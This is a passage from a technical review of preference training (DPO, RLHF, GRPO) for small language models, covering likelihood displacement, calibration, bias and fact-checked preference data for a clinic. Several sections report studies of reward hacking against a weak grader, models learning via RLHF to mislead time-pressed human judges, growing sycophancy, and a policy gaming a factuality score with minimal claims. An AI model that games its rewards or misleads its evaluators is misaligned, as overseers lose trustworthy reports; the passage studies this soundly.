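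The contrast within each pair probably explains why this result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model's own answers make the best safety pairs. Wang and colleagues paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest, whereas most of Razin and colleagues' pairs set one refusal against another. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since DPO was safest in their study when every pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always fails like this, and many developers have used it successfully. But a team trying to make a fairly safe model safer is at particular risk, because such a model will produce many pairs of refusals.

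### Other explanations and remedies

Researchers still disagree about the root cause of displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO's failure to normalise its implicit reward, which leaves the method unable to fully account for answers outside the data. *Suan* (2026), a study of safety training, attributes it to the form of the gradients, which DPO shares with many related methods. These explanations could all be partly right, since a weakness in the loss may do the most damage when the two answers in a pair are similar.

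Pipano and colleagues make the argument about the loss more exact. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a different goal, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. Each of those answers adds a penalty proportional to t · log t, where t is its new probability divided by its old one. This penalty is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. So if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as the chosen one, which is likely when each prompt has only two labelled answers, the best policy for this goal cuts the chosen answer to 37% of its original probability or less.

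Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t · log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. This gives each answer its own β, equal to the usual β divided by t. If the chosen answer falls to a tenth of its original probability, its β becomes ten times as large. In the Llama 3 experiment, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in DPO's first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO. SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model stayed at about 51% for all four epochs, so it prevented the damage without improving the summaries much.

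*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists other remedies, including longer SFT before DPO and DPO-Positive, which adds a loss term to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. Filtering is simpler but discards information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs, and reports that a method that does so beat both DPO-Positive and an added SFT term on Llama 3 8B. For a clinic, filtering by CHES score could also discard useful pairs, because two answers that differ only in the dose are likely to score high. Adding an SFT term may be safer for those pairs.

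Reinforcement learning has some protection because it scores the policy's own answers during training. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to produce audio settings in a fixed format. At low values of β, the DPO model stopped producing the format reliably, whereas the GRPO model produced it correctly every time, even without a KL penalty. This was a narrow test, and correct formatting doesn't mean the settings were good.

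Developers can watch for displacement by plotting the chosen answer's log-probability, which DPO already computes at every step. A fall is often harmless, so developers who see one should check what the model now writes.

### One epoch too many

The most severe collapse on record in this size range occurred in an 8-billion-parameter medical model. Liu and colleagues trained the model on infertility records with DPO for one epoch, then repeated the run for two epochs and for up to ten. They tested each version on 821 unseen cases.

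| | One epoch | Two epochs | Up to ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment strategy correct | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Ovarian stimulation protocol correct | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Type of infertility correct | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Average error in starting dose (international units) | 45.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

Standard IVF makes up about 60% of the records, so always recommending it would have given the right treatment strategy far more often than the two-epoch model did. The model did this poorly even though the researchers used fairly cautious settings, with a low learning rate and a β of 0.3, higher than the common 0.1.

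The longest run was supposed to stop when the validation loss stopped improving, but it produced the worst model. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found with Pythia that the loss was a poor indicator of answer quality. Measuring accuracy on a few hundred validation cases after each epoch would probably have revealed the problem.

The researchers call this a DPO collapse, but they don't report the probabilities of the chosen answers, so it isn't certain that displacement caused it. It is plausible, because in many of the training cases the starting model had got only one field wrong, or none. If the pairs set those outputs against the correct records, the two answers would often have been nearly identical. A second epoch isn't always this harmful. Llama 3's win rate for summaries fell only from 51.8% to 45.0%. Still, a short first run with a check on real outputs takes little effort.

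### Which failures are worse in small models

Researchers have observed all of these failures in small models, but they have shown only some of them to be worse there.

The evidence is clearest for small reward models, which reached lower true scores in the 2022 experiments and were more easily influenced by style in *Nemotron-Cascade*. But a small policy does not seem to over-optimise a given reward model any faster than a large one. When Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was also almost the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar with newer models, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts. The grader was the weak GPT-4o-mini,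 and a panel of three much stronger models checked the points it awarded. As training went on, the share of newly awarded points that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so its size should matter more, and in the Pythia experiments it did. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, began to over-optimise almost immediately and ended up performing much worse than the two larger models. Its implicit reward also correlated more strongly with answer length. These results come from one old model family and one main task, so they are weaker evidence than the reward-model results.

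Likelihood displacement does not appear to be specific to small models. Razin and colleagues argue that it doesn't require limited capacity, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, because it occurred even when a model had only one prompt and one token to learn. The larger models in their tests didn't consistently do better. In the "Yes over No" test, the preferred token's probability fell by 0.69 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.22 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.96 in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the safety test, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more of its refusals than the 2-billion-parameter one. The three models come from different families, so these results don't show that size makes displacement worse, but a developer can't expect to avoid it by choosing a somewhat larger model.

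## Effects of general preference data

Preference training can make a model less trustworthy even when the optimisation works as intended. Most public preference datasets record only which of two answers someone preferred, and people may prefer an answer because it agrees with them or sounds confident. A clinic that trains on such a dataset could therefore unintentionally teach its model to agree with users or sound confident.

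*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. All four models date from 2023, so their exact scores are out of date, but the study is still the broadest of its kind on small models.

### Five tests before and after training

The training data were about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). The researchers first ran SFT on the chosen answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. PPO's 6-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer in 69% of held-out pairs. The table compares the fully trained models with the base models, averaged over all four models and both methods.

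| Test | What the score counts | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "No" when asked whether a wrong action is wrong | 31% lower (better) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | "Yes" when asked to agree with a stereotype | 150% higher (worse) | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | 25% lower (worse) | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details that the prompt marks as private | 12% higher (worse) | PPO or DPO |
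| Toxicity | Toxicity of the worst of five continuations | Negligible | – |

These percentages are relative to the starting scores. On the ethics test, the base models missed 56.8% of the wrong actions on average, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The rate fell by 18.5 percentage points (33%) with PPO and 16.5 points (29%) with DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% of the 1,152 statements to more than 80%.

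The first version of Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) has tables of absolute scores. These are the results for its two largest Pythia models.

| Test | Parameters | Base model | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed | 2.8 billion | 96.9% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 97.8% |
| | 6.9 billion | 37.8% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 53.9% |
| Stereotypes agreed with | 2.8 billion | 25.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 74.9% |
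| | 6.9 billion | 37.5% | 86.0% | 100% | 80.1% |
| TruthfulQA questions correct | 2.8 billion | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| | 6.9 billion | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Private details revealed | 2.8 billion | 82.4% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 16.5% |
| | 6.9 billion | 91.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% |

The two versions report different results for DPO. In the first, DPO worsened the ethics scores and greatly reduced the 2.8-billion-parameter model's privacy leaks. In the final version, DPO improved the ethics scores and increased leaks, much as PPO did. The scoring of the ethics and stereotype tests had changed from comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to evaluating the model's written answers. The model DPO started from may have changed too. In the first version, the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model's TruthfulQA score is close to the base model's and 20 points above the SFT model's,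 which suggests that DPO skipped the SFT stage. If so, DPO's better scores in that version come partly from avoiding SFT on these answers, and the table isn't a fair comparison of DPO with PPO.

### What the scores can show

Each TruthfulQA question had four or five options, so random guessing would score 20–25%. The 6.9-billion-parameter model fell to about that level after SFT and PPO, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model fell well below it. A model can score below chance by tending to choose the misconceptions among the options or by failing to give a usable answer. The models had to repeat the correct option, and in an example from the paper, a model gave the number of one option with the words of another. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter base models followed the format about 97% of the time, but Li and colleagues give no such figures for the trained models. Some of the apparent loss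 of truthfulness may therefore be a reduced ability to follow the format.

A more serious problem with the ethics and stereotype tests is that the right answer never varied within either test. All 983 actions in the ethics test were wrong, so the right answer was always "Yes, it is wrong", and the right answer about stereotypes was always "No". A model that says "Yes" more often will improve on the first test and get worse on the second. After PPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter model favoured "Yes" on 79% of the ethics questions and 100% of the stereotype questions, up from 3% and 25%. The gain in ethics and the rise in bias could therefore both come from a greater tendency to answer "Yes". DPO in the first version doesn't fit this explanation, since it raised agreement with stereotypes but not with the ethics questions. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test and statements that contradict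 the stereotypes to the stereotype test would have separated moral judgement from a tendency to agree.

The stereotype scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When told that it need not follow human morals and should preferably be biased, the 6.9-billion-parameter model without preference training agreed with 99.5% of the statements, up from 37.5%. Preference training therefore changed how readily the model expressed agreement, but the test can't show whether it also changed any underlying association.

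In the privacy test, a prompt might list several people's phone numbers, say that phone numbers are private, and then ask for one of them. Before any further training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model revealed 92% of such details, while a 70-million-parameter model revealed only 17%, probably because it often couldn't find the right number. The test therefore measures both how well a model can find the information and how often it withholds it. A relative rise of 12% could mean an increase from 83% to 93%, and both rates are too high for use in a clinic.

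The test also does not cover memorisation of training data, which matters if a clinic trains a model on patients' messages. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to study this. It adds different numbers of synthetic privacy pairs to a fixed set of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, trains with DPO, and uses planted strings to check for memorisation.

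### Why ordinary judgements might have these effects

Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data train a model to agree with the user. If labellers prefer answers that accept the premise of a question, the model learns to accept premises, including stereotypes. The same tendency could explain the privacy result, because revealing a phone number complies with the user's latest request.

Some HH-RLHF pairs reinforce poor answers more directly. One prompt asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen answer starts with "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not". The data also help explain why toxicity hardly changed. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO use the difference between chosen and rejected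 answers, which pushes the model toward less toxic output.

The researchers also estimated which training examples had caused each change by checking how closely the gradient from each example matched the change in the model's answers. They then picked out some examples they expected to do harm, and the estimates mostly matched this expectation. However, they didn't retrain the models without those examples, so they haven't shown that removing them would help.

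SFT caused most of the damage to the bias and truthfulness scores, which makes the damage harder to attribute to labellers' judgements. Those judgements affect SFT only by determining which answers the model is trained on. Repeating SFT on the rejected answers would show whether the labellers' choices mattered, or whether imitating this kind of conversation is enough to make a model agreeable.

The rise in sycophancy after Olmo 3's DPO stage is better evidence that preference training itself can increase agreement. No study seems to have repeated all five tests on a current small model. Preference training on human judgements shouldn't be expected to remove bias. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of gender and social bias.

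Labellers may also reward fluent, persuasive answers because they don't have time to check the facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers about long texts and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people that they were right, but no better at the tasks. A LessWrong post, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, disputes this finding. It reports that the result didn't hold up after problems in the experiments were fixed, but acknowledges that its own evidence isn't comprehensive. It accepts that an incentive to mislead may exist, but doubts that these experiments show how strongly standard RLHF acts on it.

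### Why other studies found gains in truthfulness

Several studies in this size range found that preference training raised TruthfulQA scores. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on HH-RLHF itself raised Tülu 2's score by 9 points, so the choice of dataset can't be the whole explanation.

The most important difference is probably the starting point. Tülu 2's gain is measured from a model that had already been through SFT on a broad set of instructions. Li and colleagues measured from the base model, so their 25% loss includes the loss from SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen answers, which accounts for most of it. If the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the first version did start DPO from the SFT model, then DPO raised its score from 25.6% to 30.5%, and the effect of DPO was positive in both studies. Janiak and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but different SFT and preference data,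 and DPO slightly raised factuality scores relative to SFT.

Results also depend on how answers are scored. The Tülu 2 figure is for written answers, which a model can improve partly through style, but gains also appear on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DPO version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral answered 61.8% of questions correctly, up from 57.0% after SFT. PPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 41.1% to 46.5% when it was prompted to answer directly, but its score fell slightly, from 41.7% to 41.1%, when it was prompted to reason first.

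General preference data don't necessarily make a small model less truthful. The larger risk seems to come from using the chosen answers as SFT examples for a model that hasn't first been trained on better instruction data. A clinic can avoid this by starting from a good SFT model and testing it before and after each training stage.

### Stated confidence

A model that is sometimes wrong is safer if users can tell from its confidence when to check its answers. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model answers 100 questions about drug doses with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, its confidence is 20 points too high. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

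Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They took identical answers and attached a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models generally gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when labellers had rejected the answer. The implicit reward of a 7-billion-parameter DPO model had the same bias, so DPO doesn't avoid the problem by omitting a separate reward model.

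The researchers conclude that PPO makes models more overconfident, but its effect on stated confidence appears small in their figures. Averaged over six tests with direct answers, Mistral's calibration error was about 0.40 after SFT, after PPO and after DPO. Llama 3's fell slightly with PPO, from 0.43 to 0.41. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, as seems likely, PPO raised their average stated confidence by about one percentage point. Llama 3's accuracy rose by more than that, so its calibration error fell.

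Both models were badly overconfident before preference training. After SFT, Llama 3 solved 12% of school word problems when it couldn't show its working, but its stated confidence was about 98%. After PPO, it solved 11% with 99% confidence. Across all six tests, its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Both before and after PPO, a right answer would have received higher confidence than a wrong one about 55% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

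### Confidence in the probabilities

A developer can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. There is a stronger reason to expect preference training to damage this measure, because even training that works perfectly can turn a slight preference into near certainty. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and 60% of labellers prefer the first. Under the formula for the optimal policy π* that RLHF and DPO share, the first answer becomes 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as the second. At β = 1, the first answer gets 60%, matching the labellers. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 58 and the first answer gets 98%.

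Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* and argue that it carries over to exam questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they tested, which included an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, had calibration errors of 14% to 20%. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers reduced these to between 2% and 7%. One version of their method groups the training questions by the model's confidence, measures the model's accuracy in each group, and trains its confidence towards that accuracy.

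Newer models have the same problem. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured average calibration errors of 0.16 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.26 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 over seven tests. Larger models in the same families did better, with 0.12 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.16 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 had the lowest error of all, at 0.11, so size isn't the only factor.

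Xie and colleagues then trained the small Qwen3 with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same task data. SFT reduced its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. The data covered the tests themselves, so the experiment compares the algorithms and doesn't show the effect of general preference data. They attribute the difference to what each method rewards. If option A is right in 70% of similar questions, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. A policy that gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer does best by choosing A every time. DPO rewards a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers, which also pushes probabilities towards the extremes.

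A model may also become worse at detecting its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a study of DPO for reasoning, the starting model flagged 67.8% of its errors when it checked its work. After DPO, two versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs. The trained models were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to detect. Even so, a clinic that relies on a model to flag doubtful answers should retest this ability after training.

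### Repairing calibration

DPO can improve calibration if the preference pairs are designed for it. Leng and colleagues added pairs that preferred high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. This reduced the DPO-trained Mistral's average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.26. Ordinary DPO on the same answers reduced it to 0.32, so more than half of the improvement came from the extra training data rather than the confidence preferences. For PPO, they changed the reward to favour high confidence when an answer scored above the recent average and low confidence when it scored below, which reduced Llama 3's error from 0.41 to 0.33.

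Preference labels depend on which answer people or a reward model preferred, so they carry over any mistakes those judges made about the facts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead builds DPO pairs by correcting the confidence of each claim where it doesn't match accuracy. It uses DPO rather than GRPO for this step because answers sampled in GRPO differ in their claims as well as their confidence, which makes it hard to reward the confidence alone.

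SFT after preference training is simpler, but the choice of examples matters. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the solutions supplied with a dataset of word problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it instead on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. Better calibrated confidence can also save work. On a trivia test, searching only when the model was unsure achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches. A clinic could use the same approach to decide which answers a pharmacist should check, but it would first need its own set of questions with known answers.

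## Preference data built from fact checks

Labellers often prefer confident or agreeable answers, so general preference data can make a model less truthful. A developer who has a trusted text can instead check answers against it and rank them by how much of each one is true. DPO and RLHF can both use such rankings, but checking answers is slow, which is a bigger problem for RLHF.

### From claims to preference pairs

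*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) built preference rankings without human labellers. It used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, so its scores are out of date, but later studies still use the method as a baseline.

The researchers sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about common medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a small fact-checking model checked whether the matching Wikipedia article supported each claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's FactScore. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer, and the researchers dropped ties. Ten answers make 45 pairs and six make 15, so this gave up to 13,320 pairs about people and 13,500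 about medicine. Professional fact-checkers would have needed about 440 hours to check the biographies, at about nine minutes each. *FLAME* (2024) describes building biography pairs the same way from 4,950 answers.

The ranking depends only on the share of true claims. An answer with 6 true claims out of 8 therefore beats one with 8 out of 12, even though the second contains more correct information.

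Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answers it 20 times. If 18 of the answers agree, the claim scores 0.9. The reasoning is that consistent answers are more likely to be correct, but a misconception that the model repeats every time also scores well. The score also counts the largest group of answers whether or not that group matches the claim. A claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute would still score 0.9 if 18 of the 20 answers were "cello".

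After DPO on the source-checked pairs, 10.5% of the claims in biographies written by Llama 2 were wrong, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with ordinary RLHF. For medical questions, the error rate was 21.7%, compared with 36.4%. These are reductions of 58% and 40%. With the consistency-based pairs, the error rates were 15.4% for biographies and 29.6% for medical questions. The preference data differed as well as the training method, so these results don't show that DPO makes models more truthful than RLHF does.

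The researchers had used FactScore both to label the training pairs and to grade the results, so they paid people to check some of Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical questions. The improvement was therefore real, although about one in six medical claims was still wrong.

### Correcting an existing dataset

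Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started from a general preference dataset and corrected it. In their method, F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini first marks every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. F-DPO then changes the loss for every pair that has one answer of each kind to

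−log σ(β · (m − λ)),

where m is the gap that DPO normally trains on, log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The margin λ makes the model widen this gap further before the loss becomes small. All other pairs keep the standard DPO loss.

The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, only the chosen answer was factual. In another 15,000 both answers were factual, and in the remaining 10,000 both were hallucinated. To get enough contrast, the researchers had a language model rewrite some correct answers with two or three plausible errors.

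They trained seven instruction-tuned models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 on factuality. The hallucination rate here is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
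| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues blame preference labels that reward fluent, confident answers. Some of the increases may be due to chance. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. At that size, probably only the increases for Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 2B are more than noise. Training ran for three epochs, and if that included standard DPO, over-optimisation could also explain some of the increase.

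F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models and clearly improved five of them over their starting point. The exceptions were the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 9B improved by about two answers in 500. Gemma 2 2B ended at 11.6%, about nine answers in 500 worse than before any training, despite the claim in the paper's abstract of consistent improvement over the base models. That difference is small enough that F-DPO may not have harmed the model, but there is no sign that it helped.

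Tests on five of the models measured the effect of each change separately. Swapping the misordered pairs without adding the margin left Qwen2 7B at 17.6% and Llama 3 8B at 26.0%, about where they had been before training. Adding only the margin gave 15.0% and 23.4%, and making both changes gave 8.2% and 15.4%. The margin-only results for Qwen2 7B are identical to those for Qwen3 8B on all three measures, so one set may be a copying error.

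### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so F-DPO could have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's assessments had a correlation of 0.8 with human ones. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out consistent errors by GPT-4o-mini.

The judge also seems to have scored more than factual accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The standard DPO model complied, and the judge gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model declined and got 9. Some of the fall in "hallucinations" may therefore come from the model refusing more harmful requests, which is useful but doesn't make it more accurate on factual questions such as drug doses.

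On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, most of the benefit disappeared. F-DPO raised Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate from 1.7% to 3.0% and lowered Llama 3.2 1B's from 11.0% to 9.0%. The other five models changed by about one percentage point or less. Most models had little room to improve on this test, but the gap between Qwen3 8B's 42.4% on another set of prompts and its 1.7% here, both before training, must come from very different prompts or a judge that behaved differently.

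TruthfulQA results give F-DPO some support that doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5 14B chose the right option on 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. SFT on factual answers lowered the score to 39.3%, so imitating checked answers worked less well than contrasting them with false ones. Surface clues in the test could explain part of F-DPO's gain.

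### What a margin of 100 does

The paper doesn't report β. The researchers used Hugging Face's TRL training library, and the *TRL documentation* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β and uses 0.1 in its example. At β = 0.1, a margin of 100 subtracts 10 from the gap between the two implicit rewards. That gap is zero at the start of training, so the margin raises the initial loss from 0.69 to 10.

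Each pair's weight in the update matters more than the loss. The next table shows how this weight changes with the margin at β = 0.1.

| Gap between implicit rewards | Weight in standard DPO | Weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

Each fact-contrasting pair therefore counts twice as much as an ordinary pair at first, and about eight times as much once both have a gap of 2. For any β, the weight falls back to 0.5 only when m reaches 100. By then, the factual answer's probability relative to the false one has grown by a factor of e^100, far more than the model needs to prefer the factual answer.

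With λ = 100, DPO's weight on these pairs barely fades during training, so the loss is close to that of the unweighted method that made Rafailov and colleagues' summaries degenerate. F-DPO avoided this, perhaps because the learning rate was very low (1.8 × 10⁻⁶) and more than half the pairs kept the ordinary loss. A developer who uses the same margin with a higher learning rate should watch for likelihood displacement. A smaller margin may be enough, because at β = 0.1 a margin of 20 already gives a starting weight of 0.88.

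### Training on individual sentences

F-DPO's labels cover whole answers, but most long answers mix true and false sentences. DPO therefore raises the probability of any false sentences in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of any true sentences in the rejected one.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a fact-checking model to label each sentence in the chosen and rejected answers as true or false. Its loss includes only the true sentences from the chosen answer and the false ones from the rejected answer. On 177 questions about unfamiliar topics, this training raised the share of correct sentences in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's answers from 49% to 78%. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs raised it to 68%.

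The fact-checking model that graded the answers had also labelled the training data. When the researchers graded the answers with FactScore instead, accuracy rose only from 19% to 26%, while ordinary DPO reached 23%. Accuracy improved by both measures, but the fact-checking model gave a larger improvement and a starting accuracy of at least 50%.

The source of the answers mattered more than the masking. Pairs written by a different 7-billion-parameter model gave 59% instead of 78%, which matches Wang and colleagues' finding for safety pairs. Covering more topics also helped. Training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave 69%, while three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65%. A clinic with a limited budget for checking should probably cover more drugs before asking more questions about each one.

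### Fact checks as rewards

Reinforcement learning can use the same checks as a reward, but it has to run them during training, which gives DPO a clear practical advantage. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one recent checker can take several minutes to verify a single answer. Tian and colleagues' pairs required checking 8,360 answers. A GRPO run like Hossain and Karmaker's generates about 400,000 answers, and checking them at three minutes each would take 20,000 hours of computing, although many checks can run in parallel.

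The same paper warns that optimising for factuality alone can have unintended results. A policy can get a perfect score by making one safe claim per answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by rewarding both precision, the share of the answer's claims that are true, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose a good answer about a drug should contain 20 facts. An answer that states only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, for a total of 1.1 if the two count equally. An answer that states 14 of them and makes six false claims scores 0.7 on both, for a total of 1.4, so the reward favours the longer answer.

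Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for every prompt, so the paper uses verified facts that the base model can already express. A checklist prepared before training and a reward model for truthfulness replace slow searches. This limits training mostly to bringing out what the model already knows.

Fact checks can also cover the reasoning before an answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer, so a correct answer reached through false steps gets a lower reward. In related work, *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) bases its rewards for individual steps on a text corpus, and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses rubrics to reward long answers.

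### More knowledge or fewer claims

Preference training reweights answers the model can already give, so it should add few new facts. But a model can improve its accuracy by making fewer claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, six of them true, and the model drops its four lowest-confidence claims. If three of those are false, five of the remaining six claims are true. Accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, but the answer contains one fewer true claim.

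Counting true and false claims separately shows how much of this happens. The table gives the average number per answer, as counted by FactScore.

| Starting model and training | Test | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B after SFT, source-checked pairs | Biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| | Medical | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B after SFT, consistency pairs | Biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
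| | Medical | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, source-checked pairs | Biographies | 19.0 → 19.9 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| | Medical | 9.6 → 9.4 | 5.5 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mask-DPO | Biographies | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |

Only the first row shows a large rise in true claims. The people in the test were not in the training data, so the preference pairs can't have taught the model facts about them. The SFT model was trained on answers written by the older Llama 1 and made far fewer true claims than Llama-2-Chat did. DPO probably recovered knowledge that this SFT had hidden. When the researchers started from Llama-2-Chat, the number of true claims hardly changed.

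Mask-DPO cut the average biography from 48 claims to 27. The model kept 72% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Gu and colleagues point out that the trained model's accuracy (39%) came close to that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (40%). But the larger model stated almost twice as many true facts per biography.

Gu and colleagues argue that training changed what the model knows. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest share of correct sentences. If training had only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should have matched the trained one given enough attempts, as an earlier study found in mathematics. But the untrained model reached 81%, compared with 94% for the trained one.

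This evidence is weaker than it seems because training had also shortened the average answer to the same questions from 5.3 sentences to 4.0, and a shorter answer is easier to get entirely right. The gap also narrowed from 23 points with one attempt to 13 points with 256 attempts. Short questions with a single correct answer would be a better test, because a model can't improve its score on them by leaving things out.

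Another of the paper's experiments fits the limiting argument better. The researchers gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The share of correct sentences fell from 49% to 39%, and the number of false sentences nearly tripled, even though the reference document should have made the pairs better. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the decline. Another possible cause is that the chosen answers contained facts the model hadn't learned, so it learned to write detailed answers without having the details.

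### When a model should decline to answer

Whether a model learns to say "I don't know" depends on how the scoring treats that reply. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is above c/(1 + c). If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always best. The threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 90% when c = 9. A clinic could set a high c for questions about doses and a low c for questions about opening hours.

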